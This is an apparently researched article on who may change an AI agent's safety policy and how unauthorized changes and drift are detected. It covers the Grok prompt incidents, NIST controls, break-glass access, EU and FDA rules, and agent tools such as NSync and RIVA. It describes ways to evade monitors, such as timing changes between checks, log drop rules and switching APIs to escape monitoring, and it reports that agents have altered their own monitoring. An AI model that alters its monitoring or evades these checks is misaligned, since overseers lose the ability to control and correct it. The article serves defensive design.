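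Approving an action also differs from changing a rule. If an agent asks whether it may delete a file and the user clicks "allow once", the answer applies to that file and the rule stays the same. A button labeled "always allow" adds a permission that will still apply next month. A sealed policy can require the agent to ask the user, but it can't offer "always allow" as an answer. A product that offers both buttons should make clear which one creates a lasting permission.

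### The organization that deploys the agent

The shop has the strongest case for being allowed to change the policy. It knows why the limit is $100, it pays for mistaken refunds, and it gets the complaints if the agent refuses a customer. NIST expects a senior official to formally accept the risk of running a system before the system starts running. At the shop, that official might be the head of finance, who could decide how much the agent may lose in a day.

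One person in an organization may change a policy without approval. The chatbot Grok had three bad changes in 2025, and individual employees of its developer, xAI, made at least two of them without approval. Grok was answering questions on the social network X rather than paying refunds, but its system prompt was a text policy that employees could change for every user at once.

Newsday (2025) reported that an xAI employee changed Grok's prompt at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service. Users noticed, and a computer scientist tested the behavior by sending Grok a photograph from a dog show. xAI published its explanation late the next day.

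xAI called the change unauthorized in a statement quoted by IT-Online. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but the employee had bypassed it. xAI promised additional checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and set up a team to respond at any hour to bad answers that automated systems missed.

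In a similar incident in February, an employee had instructed Grok to censor criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. According to Newsday, xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee hadn't asked anyone at the company for confirmation and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". If so, xAI was relying on employees to know they should ask, and three months later another employee could still change the prompt alone.

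At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code that ran before Grok's model received a user's post, rather than editing the prompt itself. The update added old instructions to what the model read, including one that told it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Grok then posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement, which attributed the posts partly to instructions that made Grok echo the tone of extremist posts in the same thread.

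Staff noticed the responses on the morning of July 8 and ran experiments to find which lines caused them. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X, which puts the shutdown at around 3 p.m. Grok therefore probably kept posting for at least three hours after staff noticed. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt, Engadget reported.

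Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, found that the July line about political correctness had never appeared in the prompts xAI published, so the controls from May didn't give outsiders the chance they should have had to spot it. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended publishing them automatically with each deployment. xAI didn't say in its statement whether anyone had reviewed the July update, so the new review may have missed the problem or may not have covered that code.

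A company that restricts who can edit the prompt file therefore also has to restrict who can edit the programs that add text to the prompt. At the shop, a developer who maintains the order-lookup code could add a sentence to every order record, and the model would read it along with the shop's rules. The policy engine would still enforce the $100 limit, but the model might not follow an instruction about when to ask for a photograph.

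### Separation of duties and two-person approval

Companies had to control insiders' access long before they had chatbots, and NIST's SP 800-53 collects the usual methods. One is separation of duties, which divides a sensitive job so that nobody can abuse it alone. NIST advises that people who administer access permissions shouldn't also administer the audit records. A supervisor who can edit both the refund limit and the log could raise the limit, send a refund to a friend and erase the evidence.

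Two controls in the catalog deal directly with changes. Under CM-3, "configuration change control", the organization decides which kinds of change need approval, considers how each proposed change would affect security and privacy, and records its decision. It makes only the approved changes, keeps a record of them, and assigns a group such as a change board to oversee the work. CM-5, "access restrictions for change", requires the organization to document and enforce restrictions on who can make a change.

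xAI's account of the May incident suggests that it had something like CM-3 without enough of CM-5. A review process existed, but an employee could go around it. One of the optional additions to CM-3 closes this gap by having software block every change until the required approvals arrive.

For its most sensitive settings, an organization can add what NIST calls dual authorization, or two-person control. Two qualified people must approve and carry out the change, and both are accountable for it. If the shop wanted to raise its refund limit from $100 to $150, the process might work like this:

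1. The sales manager proposes the new limit and writes down the reason.
2. A fraud analyst estimates how much more the shop could lose, and an engineer tests the new rule on sample requests.
3. The analyst and the engineer approve the change from their own accounts. The policy service checks that neither of them proposed it.
4. The service loads the new limit or, in a sealed design, the build system starts a release.
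5. The service records all three names in a log that none of them can edit.

With this process, an intruder needs to control two approvers instead of one. The protection disappears if one administrator can create accounts, because that person could invent a second approver. The shop should have different people create accounts and approve policies, and give the service a list of approvers that no single person can change.

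Two approvers catch fewer bad changes than they would if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose a reviewer misses 20 of every 100 bad changes. A second reviewer whose mistakes were unrelated to the first one's would catch 16 of those 20, leaving 4. But if 15 of the 20 involve a setting with a misleading name that everybody at the shop misunderstands, the second reviewer catches only 4 of the other 5, and 16 bad changes still get through. The fraud analyst is useful as an approver partly because an analyst will make different mistakes from an engineer.

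Approvers can also conspire, so NIST suggests rotating the duty among several people. Laziness is probably a more common problem. Two approvers may each sign off on a change without reading it carefully because they assume the other has.

An AI model could review policy changes in addition to the human approvers. Cloudflare now has AI reviewers check all its code against the engineering rules it wrote after its outages, and it requires additional human review of any code that seems to break a rule. Letting a model replace the second human approver would be riskier, especially if the same model also runs the agent, because a misleading explanation that fooled the agent might also fool the reviewer.

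None of these controls requires a sealed policy, since a live service can also wait for two approvals, and a sealed release can go out with only one. NIST lets organizations decide which of their settings need two approvals. It is developing versions of the catalog's controls for single agents and multi-agent systems, which may give companies more specific advice.

### Break-glass access

Two-person approval is hard to get when only one supervisor is on duty at 3 a.m. Break-glass access lets someone bypass the usual approval in an emergency. The system logs each use and immediately alerts other people, and a colleague later reviews whether the use was justified.

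The emergency route also has to work when the normal login system doesn't. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, so its outages kept staff from the tools they needed to restore service. Cloudflare had an emergency route, but only a handful of people could use it, and it gave access to few tools.

After the outages, Cloudflare reviewed the tools engineers need to monitor, debug and change live systems. It built backup authorization routes for 18 key services, along with emergency scripts. Small teams practiced with them first, and on April 7, 2026, more than 200 people took part in a drill across the engineering department. Cloudflare says automation keeps the routes working, but engineers need practice to use them under pressure.

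The drill is better evidence than a written procedure, although the company's account gives no figures for how long people took or how many routes failed. The company's engineering department is also far larger than the shop's. The shop could run a much simpler drill once a quarter, in which the night supervisor tries to lower the limit with the normal login switched off.

Giving more people emergency access gives intruders more passwords to steal. The shop can reduce the harm from a stolen password by limiting what the emergency account can do. For example, if the account could block refunds or lower the refund limit but not raise it, an intruder could annoy customers but not take money.

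Some organizations also need a way to loosen a rule in an emergency. A hospital's ordering agent might have a spending cap that blocks orders for urgent supplies during a flood. The hospital could let one senior doctor suspend the cap. The system would then alert the finance director and automatically restore the cap after four hours, so that a forgotten exception doesn't become permanent.

If supervisors use the emergency route every week, the normal process is probably too slow for ordinary work, and the reviewer will get used to the alerts. The shop should either speed up the normal process or let supervisors change the limit on their own within a set range.

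### The model's developer

A model's developer can see attacks that no single customer would recognize. If fraudsters find a phrase that makes the model request refunds it shouldn't, one shop may see three odd cases while the developer sees thousands. The developer can also act on behalf of customers who would take weeks to respond themselves. It already has some influence over every agent's behavior through training, whatever the customer writes in the policy.

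OpenAI has a power of this kind over agents that other companies build on its models. It can stop an agent's conversation if its monitoring finds signs of misaligned behavior. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for those companies, tells them not to retry the blocked work automatically and warns that there is no general way to resume the conversation. Monitoring runs alongside the agent without holding each action until it is checked, so the agent may finish an action before OpenAI stops the conversation, and stopping it doesn't undo the action.

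The shop would have to plan for stops that come just after a payment. Staff would need to compare the payment records with the conversation, as the guide recommends, and finish the job by hand. The shop can have OpenAI send alerts for its project to a system that staff monitor.

Changing the shop's rules is a broader power than stopping a conversation, and the case for giving it to a developer is weak. The developer doesn't know about the oven recall or the vouchers. A rule added for every customer could block work that is safe for most of them, and a mistake would affect all of them at once. In the July update to Grok, an upstream change altered its behavior without any edit to the prompt that people were watching. An outside customer would have been even less able to anticipate it.

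The shop can reduce its exposure by specifying an exact model version and testing the next one before switching to it. This works only until the developer retires the old version. It also doesn't protect against changes to services around the model, such as the developer's filters.

The developer should not be able to loosen the shop's limits at all. A developer or cloud company that hosts the policy engine may be technically able to change the rules, but the shop can make this harder by signing its policies with a key that only the shop holds. The shop still has to trust the host to run the engine honestly, because a host that can replace the engine can also remove the signature check.

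When both sides have a lot at stake, they could share the decision. NIST describes a joint authorization in which officials from two organizations must agree before a system operates. A hospital might negotiate such an arrangement with its supplier for changes that affect patients, but a shop with one refund agent probably has too little bargaining power to do so.

### Who may tighten, loosen or suspend a rule

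Advocates of the three positions rarely specify what every party may do, but their designs suggest roughly the following. "The layer" means the adjustable rules in the mixed design.

| Who | Change | Sealed policy | Central live policy | Fixed core with adjustable layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Tighten | no | for its own conversation | for its own conversation |
| | Loosen | may propose a new version | may propose, and a person decides | may propose a change to the layer |
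| | Suspend | no | no | no |
| User | Tighten | through options built into the release | for the user's own account or sessions | for the user's own account or sessions |
| | Loosen | no | within a range the organization sets | within that range, and never beyond the core |
| | Suspend | no | only restrictions the user added | only restrictions the user added |
| Deploying organization | Tighten | by a new reviewed release | one authorized person, at once | one person for the layer, a new release for the core |
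| | Loosen | by a new reviewed release | two people | two people for the layer, a new release for the core |
| | Suspend | no, but staff can stop the agent | by break-glass access, with an automatic end | by break-glass access, for the layer only |
| Model's developer | Tighten | in a version the organization chooses to adopt | only limits on the developer's own service | only limits on the developer's own service |
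| | Loosen | no | no | no |
| | Suspend | no | no | no |

The three designs differ most in what the organization's own staff may do while the agent is running. None of them lets the agent loosen its own limits or lets the developer loosen the organization's. Under a sealed policy, the night supervisor can respond to a bad limit only by stopping the agent or one of its tools, while a live policy allows more responses, some of them bad.

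The mixed design must specify who can move rules between the core and the layer. If the person who edits the layer can also move rules out of the core, that person can remove any protection the core provides. Moving a rule should therefore require the same release and two approvals as changing the core.

zredlined's change to OpenShell would let a program approve some of the agent's proposals, so the agent could loosen the layer without a person deciding each time. The people who wrote the program's criteria would have made those decisions in advance, so the criteria would need as much protection as the core. Restarting an agent that staff have stopped changes no rule, but it restores the agent's power to act, so the shop should decide beforehand whether the person who stopped it may restart it alone.

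### When the law requires fresh approval

For some systems, the organization can't decide alone, because a regulator has to approve certain changes or the law requires a new assessment. The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. A provider must assess whether such a system meets these requirements before putting it on the market, and again after a "substantial modification".

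The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A company that makes such a change to somebody else's high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties.

Suppose a bank uses an agent to assess loan applications. If the provider's assessment covered a stated range of approval thresholds, the bank can change the threshold within that range without triggering a new assessment. Removing the requirement that a person check each refusal would probably be a substantial modification, because the Act requires human oversight. That single change could make the bank legally responsible as the provider. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so this rule wouldn't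 apply to it.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys and elevators.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get some changes approved in advance. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test and release each one, and the changes' benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

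For example, the maker of software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require the new version to find at least as many strokes as the old one on a fixed set of test scans. In its guidance, the FDA also asks makers to specify whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether every device will get the same ones. The agency therefore doesn't rule out devices that change while in use, but it expects to see the limits on those changes first.

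Under both systems, a sealed release can be a substantial modification, and a live change may need no new approval if the first assessment covered it, so the way a change is delivered doesn't determine whether it needs review. Both come closest to the mixed design, in which the operator or maker can make changes within an approved range and anything beyond it needs a new review. They also give companies a reason to decide early which settings they will want to adjust, because an unplanned change may be delayed by months.

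General rules on who may change an AI company's safeguards are only beginning to appear in the United States. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, now has its first deadlines. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could include separation of duties or two-person approval at the model developers. The shop isn't a party to the accord, so it would still have to write its own rules for who may raise a refund limit.

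## How drift and unauthorized changes arise and are detected

A rule about who may raise the refund limit helps only if the shop notices when somebody breaks it. Intruders break such rules, and so do engineers trying to fix something.

### Why engineers edit live systems

Infrastructure as code means describing servers, networks and permissions in versioned files, from which tools build them. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with a major cloud provider to explain why engineers bypass these files. In an emergency, they apply a fix directly and never copy it into the code. When they tune performance, they try many values, and clicking a button is quicker than deploying code for each trial. When they debug, they turn on extra logs or dashboards, which the code tools support poorly. All of these changes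 can be reasonable, but they cause drift when nobody adds them to the code afterward. The paper doesn't give the number of interviews, and it isn't evidence of how often engineers make live edits.

The same could happen at the shop. A supervisor might lower the limit during a wave of fraud, or a manager might try $120 and then $150 to see how many cases still reach staff. A developer investigating a complaint might switch the policy engine to log-only mode and forget to switch it back.

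Drift can also begin without an edit. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fault at the cloud provider that leaves a new server without its firewall rules, while the infrastructure-as-code tool Terraform reports success. A sealed deployment could therefore start with settings that nobody approved.

Surveys suggest that live edits are common, though the figures come from Firefly, which sells drift detection. *The State of IaC 2025* (Firefly, 2025) reports that 89 percent of respondents had adopted infrastructure as code, but only 6 percent had put their whole cloud into it. Fewer than a third monitored drift continuously, 17 percent had no process for detecting it, and 40 percent of teams took days to weeks to correct it.

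A year later, 48 percent of teams were changing live systems outside their code several times a week, according to Firefly's *The Agentic Era Widened IaC's Maturity Gap* (2026). The article also reports that 35 percent of respondents connected drift to "multiple" costly incidents. Firefly's *The State of IaC 2026* (2026) makes the weaker claim that a third connected drift to one costly incident.

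Firefly describes both samples only as "hundreds" of people, though *The Maturing State of Infrastructure as Code in 2025* (Firefly, 2025) reports that the 2024 survey had more than 350 respondents. With a sample that size, chance alone could move the 35 percent by about five points either way. Self-selection probably matters more, because the questionnaire, Firefly's *2025 State of Infrastructure as Code* (2025), was a six-minute online form with a raffle for a game console, and people who have had trouble with drift may be more likely to fill it in. The surveys are fair evidence that many teams routinely edit live systems, but they give only a weak indication of how many incidents drift causes.

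A written ban on live edits wouldn't remove the reasons engineers make them. If the console still accepts edits, somebody under pressure will make one and then have a motive to hide it, which makes the drift harder to detect. The operator would need a technical lock, plus quick alternatives to what engineers now do by hand: a stop control for emergencies, a test copy for trying new limits, and extra logging that developers can turn on without changing the safety policy.

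A lock also protects only the settings the team has recorded. Respondents to Firefly's survey ranked immutability and confidence in rebuilding as the greatest benefit of infrastructure as code, yet only 11 percent had a tested disaster recovery plan. A refund agent has far fewer settings than a company's whole cloud, so the shop has a better chance of recording them all.

### Five ways to find a changed limit

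Suppose somebody raises the live limit from $100 to $1,000 without approval. The most direct way to detect the change is with a program that reads the approved limit from the repository, queries the policy engine for the limit in force, and reports any difference.

Terraform makes this comparison only for cloud resources it already manages, so it doesn't include a second gateway to the payment system that an engineer creates by hand. HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, also notes that its drift detection doesn't report outside changes that leave the written configuration valid. If the shop's file doesn't specify whether the engine must block refunds or only log them, a switch to log-only mode may not conflict with the file and so may go unreported.

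The shop can also read change logs. AWS's CloudTrail service records changes made through a web console, a command line or a program, along with the account responsible. If someone changes a limit at 9:02 and restores it at 9:12, the log still contains the 9:02 change. But CloudTrail may miss an edit to a file inside a server, because the edit may not pass through AWS's interfaces. It also records an intruder who logs in with a supervisor's password as the supervisor.

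Anyone who can alter the log can hide a change. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes a way to detect this tampering. CloudTrail hashes each log file and signs a list of the new hashes every hour. Each list includes the previous list's signature, so a missing list can be detected. Turning on the feature only creates the lists, and somebody still has to check the logs against them.

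Hashes can also detect changes to the policy itself. The engine checks a signed bundle's hash when it loads the bundle, and the shop can repeat the check while the agent runs. The shop should hash the rules the engine is using. If it hashes the file on disk while the engine has a different copy in memory, the hashes will match even though the engine is still applying the $1,000 limit.

Another method is to check the policy version recorded with each decision. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes logs that include this version. The entry for a $900 refund at 9:05 would show an unapproved version, and the shop could then find every other refund made under it.

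These logs can have gaps. Open Policy Agent discards entries when decisions arrive faster than a limit the operator can set. It also lets teams write "drop rules", in the same language as the policy, that exclude chosen decisions from the log. Someone who can edit the policy may therefore be able to hide every refund above $100. The shop can catch this by comparing the number of logged approvals with the payment company's records.

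Finally, the shop can keep sending forbidden test requests after a release. Every few minutes, a program asks for a $900 refund on a fake order and confirms the engine refuses it. This tests the whole path, so it reveals an engine in log-only mode even if every file is correct. The refund should go to an account the shop owns, in case the request succeeds. But an intruder who knows about the fake order could loosen the policy and write an exception that still refuses that order, so the test would miss the change.

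The methods miss different things:

| What happened | Compare settings or hashes | Read the change log | Record the version with each decision | Send a forbidden request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supervisor raises the limit and forgets it | yes, at the next check | yes, with a name | yes, at the next refund | yes, at the next test |
| An intruder raises it for ten minutes | only if a check falls in that time | yes, under the stolen name | yes, if the agent requests a refund in that time | only if a test falls in that time |
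| An operator switches the engine to log-only mode | only if the approved settings include the mode | yes | no, the rules keep their version | yes, at the next test |
| The agent gets its own password for the payment system | no | only if the payment system logs new passwords | no, those refunds bypass the engine | no, unless the test uses that password |
| A reviewer approves $1,000 by mistake | no | no, the change looks normal | no, the version is approved | yes, if the test's author knows the right limit |

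The last row is a reminder that most drift detection treats the approved file as correct.

### How much happens before anyone knows

Microsoft has a service that checks settings inside servers every 15 minutes. If changes come at random moments, each one goes unseen for half that time on average:

average delay = 15 minutes ÷ 2 = 7.5 minutes = 450 seconds

450 seconds × 4 actions per second = 1,800 actions

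Fifty agents that each make a tool call every 12.5 seconds together make four calls a second. If their policy is checked every 15 minutes, an unauthorized change made just after a check would affect 3,600 calls before the next one. An intruder who knows the schedule can time a change this way, or can raise a limit in the policy after each check and restore it before the next. Checking at random times makes both harder.

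Real delays can be longer. Microsoft's service runs its checks one after another, so a slow check holds up the rest. Change logs are also delayed. According to AWS documentation quoted by the security company Tracebit, CloudTrail delivers logs about 5 minutes after a call on average, though this isn't guaranteed. At four actions a second, an agent could take another 1,200 actions before any program can read the entry.

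Correcting a drifted setting usually takes longer than detecting it. Only 7 percent of the teams in Firefly's 2026 survey could correct drift in under an hour through automation. An agent that takes four actions a second takes 14,400 in an hour, eight times as many as during the average detection delay. Checking every minute instead of every 15 minutes would prevent an average of 1,680 actions under the wrong setting, while cutting the repair from an hour to ten minutes would prevent 12,000.

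The shop could avoid most of the delay by having the payment system check the policy version. That system would accept a refund only if the engine's signed answer included an approved version, so the first refund under an altered policy would fail. The shop would then have to approve each new version in the payment system before the agents started using it, or an ordinary update would stop every refund.

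### Picking the bad change out of the good ones

Any edit to a sealed policy is suspicious, but when a policy can be changed at runtime, most edits are legitimate. If supervisors make three authorized changes a day and an intruder makes one a year, a system that sends an alert for every change would catch an intrusion in about one of every 1,100 alerts, and people would soon stop reading them.

The shop can recover most of the sealed design's advantage by requiring an approval number for each change. The policy service records the number with the new rule, and the detector raises an alarm only when a change has no matching approval. Neither design would detect a change that an intruder got approved.

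Teams that can't match changes to approvals have to sort them by importance. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, tested a tool called tfdrift, which gives each change one of four severity levels according to the kind of setting involved. Bhagvanthakur introduced 62 changes in a test environment on AWS, of which 34 were routine adjustments to the number of servers and 8 affected security. Showing only the top two levels cut the alerts from 62 to 17 and kept 7 of the 8 security changes (87.5 percent, although the paper reports 94 percent). The eighth, a change to the software that runs a cloud function, was left out because the tool had rated it medium.

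The shop's refund limit could disappear in the same way. tfdrift rates any setting that its rules don't cover as medium, and a standard list of cloud settings is unlikely to include a refund limit. The tool also ignores values, so it would rate a cut from $100 to $90 the same as a rise to $1,000. The shop would have to write its own rule, preferably one that treats any increase as urgent.

A detector can also fail without anyone noticing. When Bhagvanthakur first ran tfdrift, it couldn't scan 80 percent of the projects because files were missing. After a fix, it still couldn't scan 15 percent. The shop should count a check that didn't run as a problem, not as a clean result.

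### AI agents that look for drift or record it

After finding drift, somebody has to either restore the approved setting or update the file to match the live one. Yang and colleagues built a system called NSync to update the files:

1. NSync reads the cloud's change log and discards calls that changed nothing.
2. A model labels each remaining call, for example as creating, deleting or updating something. Ordinary code then removes changes that didn't last, such as a server that somebody created and later deleted.
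3. An agent edits the infrastructure files to match what remains. It can't safely try its edits on the live cloud, so it consults a read-only report of the remaining differences and reviews its own work.
4. After a success, the agent can save notes about the project for next time.

The researchers created 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects, mostly by adapting AWS maintenance procedures. They compared NSync with an agent that used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but had only general tools for editing files and running commands. On a single attempt, NSync updated the files correctly in 80 percent of cases and the simpler agent in 49 percent. Given three attempts, NSync succeeded at least once in 97 percent of cases and the simpler agent in 71 percent. The three-attempt figure is useful only to a team that can tell which attempt is right. Both agents would probably do better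 with today's much stronger models.

The simpler agent sometimes decided to reapply the old files, which would have undone the engineers' changes. NSync avoids this by treating every live change as one to keep, and Yang and colleagues leave separating good changes from bad ones to future work. This is dangerous for a safety policy, because NSync would copy an intruder's $1,000 limit into the approved file and later comparisons would find no difference. The shop should therefore send every edit NSync makes to the approved file through the same review as any other policy change.

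Abuzakuk and colleagues designed RIVA for a different problem. A detecting agent's tools may return wrong answers without reporting an error. In one example, a tool checks whether a server is working by contacting a stored network address. After somebody rearranges the network, the address belongs to another machine, and the tool reports that the original server is healthy.

RIVA uses two agents. A verifier chooses what to check and interprets the results, while a second agent devises and runs the checks. The verifier may draw a conclusion only after two different checks of the same property. The researchers compared RIVA with ReAct, a common design in which one agent alternates between reasoning and using tools. Both used the open model gpt-oss-120b. In the tests, agents had to detect, locate or explain faults in cloud software:

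| | ReAct | RIVA |
|---|---|---|
| All tools working | 28.0% | 43.8% |
| One tool returning empty results | 27.3% | 50.0% |
| All tools working, three different checks required | not applicable | 0% |

RIVA scored higher with a broken tool than with working ones, so small differences between these figures probably mean little. The benchmark also tests diagnosis of faults other than drift. The score of zero arose because the test environment didn't offer three ways to check the same thing, and the agents kept looking until they ran out of steps.

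A check that fails half the time is too unreliable to be the only guard on a refund limit, which a short program can compare exactly. AI agents make more sense for large cloud systems, where nobody has a complete list of what to compare. But requiring two independent checks would suit the shop too. It could read the limit from the engine and send the $900 test request, and treat the limit as unverified if only one check ran.

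### Reversing a change or raising an alarm

Software can also restore the approved setting automatically. Microsoft's *Remediation options* describes three modes for its service. One only reports on settings, another applies them once and then reports drift, and the third corrects drift at the next check. By default, the service reports drift without correcting it. Argo CD, a tool that keeps Kubernetes systems in line with a repository, also does not reverse live changes unless an operator turns on "self-healing".

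Automatic reversal limits the loss when nobody is watching. If fraudsters collect $900 a minute and checks run every 15 minutes, the shop loses $6,750 on average before a check corrects the limit. With only an alert, the losses continue at least until somebody reads it.

But the program reverses repairs as well as attacks. Suppose the approved limit was mistakenly set at $1,000, and the night supervisor lowers it to $100 to stop a fraud. Within 15 minutes, the program raises it back to $1,000. Yang and colleagues warn that infrastructure tools overwrite live changes in this way, which can cause downtime and breaches of compliance rules.

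Automatically reversing changes can also hide an attack. In Microsoft's auto-correct mode, a server always reports "Compliant" unless an error occurs, and the service can't report corrections. An intruder could raise the limit after every check and use it for up to 15 minutes each time without affecting the compliance report. The shop would need to base its alerts on the change log instead. It would also need to control who can label its servers, because a particular label turns off correction for a customer's own settings.

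For a refund agent, it is probably best to reverse unapproved limit increases automatically, leave unapproved decreases in place, and alert somebody in both cases. The program needs a list of approved temporary exceptions with their end times, or it will cancel those exceptions. A hospital's ordering agent might need the opposite rule for some limits.

With a fixed core, the shop could always restore the core and only raise an alarm about the adjustable layer.

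### When the rule stays the same and its effect changes

A matching hash shows that the text of a rule hasn't changed, but the rule's effect also depends on the tools, the model and the rest of the system.

Suppose the shop's rule permits refunds when the "amount" is at most 100. The payment company then adds a "quantity" field to its tool so that one request can refund several identical items. The agent requests an amount of 90 and a quantity of 10. The engine compares 90 with 100 and returns "allow", and the shop pays $900. The rule's author made no mistake, and the rule's hash is unchanged.

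A new model can also change a policy's effect. Suppose the old model requests a refund in 50 of every 1,000 conversations, and its successor, which is easier to persuade, does so in 150. If the average refund is $60, the cost rises from $3,000 to $9,000 per 1,000 conversations, even though every refund is under the limit and the $900 test request is still rejected.

Sealing the policy file doesn't prevent either problem. Sealing the whole release helps more, because the shop can record the exact model, prompt, tool descriptions and rules together and retest them whenever any part changes. This works only for the parts the shop controls. A payment company, for example, can change what its tool does without changing the tool's name or description.

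The shop therefore has to keep measuring refunds after a release as well as during it. If it also compared each amount paid with the amount the engine approved, it would discover the quantity field on the first refund. A rise in the refund rate is harder to interpret because a faulty batch of kettles would also cause one. To check whether the new model caused the rise, the shop could run the old and new models on the same recorded conversations with payments turned off.

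### Keeping the detector out of the agent's reach

An agent that can change its own monitoring may do so even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI reported two such cases in October 2026. Microsoft's checking program runs inside the server it checks. If the shop ran its agent on that server with administrator rights, the agent might be able to stop the program or alter what the program reads.

The detector should run on a separate machine under a separate account, and the agent should have no access to either. The detector compares the live policy with an approved copy, which needs the same protection because someone who changed both would leave no difference to find. The detector should also send a regular signal that it is working, so that an alarm goes off if the signal stops.

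A detector only needs read access to the policy, but a program that reverses changes also needs write access. The shop should keep the two separate so that an intruder who took over the detector couldn't use it to change the policy, though they could still hide a change.

A model's developer can provide monitoring that the agent can't reach, because it runs on the developer's systems. OpenAI's monitoring service, which can stop an agent's conversation, looks for signs that the agent has misread the user's instructions in serious matters, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, it applies to the company's Astra models. For developers, the coverage depends on how their software connects to the model:

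| How the agent connects | Monitored? | Can OpenAI stop it automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with saved reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's own compaction | yes | yes |
| Responses API, with none of these | yes | no, but it can send alerts |
| Chat Completions API | no, though other safety checks apply | no |

A developer who moved the shop's agent from the Responses API to Chat Completions would end this monitoring without changing the policy. Comparing policy files would not reveal the change, so the shop should include the choice of API in its approved settings.

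The service also looks for a different problem from drift, because it compares the agent's actions with the user's instructions. The refund agent's user is the customer, so if a customer asks for $900 and the mistaken limit allows it, the service may not flag the refund. OpenAI warns that the monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and tells developers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

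This monitoring is asynchronous, so a stop can come too late to prevent a payment, and it doesn't reverse a payment already made. An alert marked "request_paused" means only that OpenAI registered a block, and the agent may still be running. The alerts don't form a complete audit history, and some arrive without a reason, so the shop still needs its own decision log.
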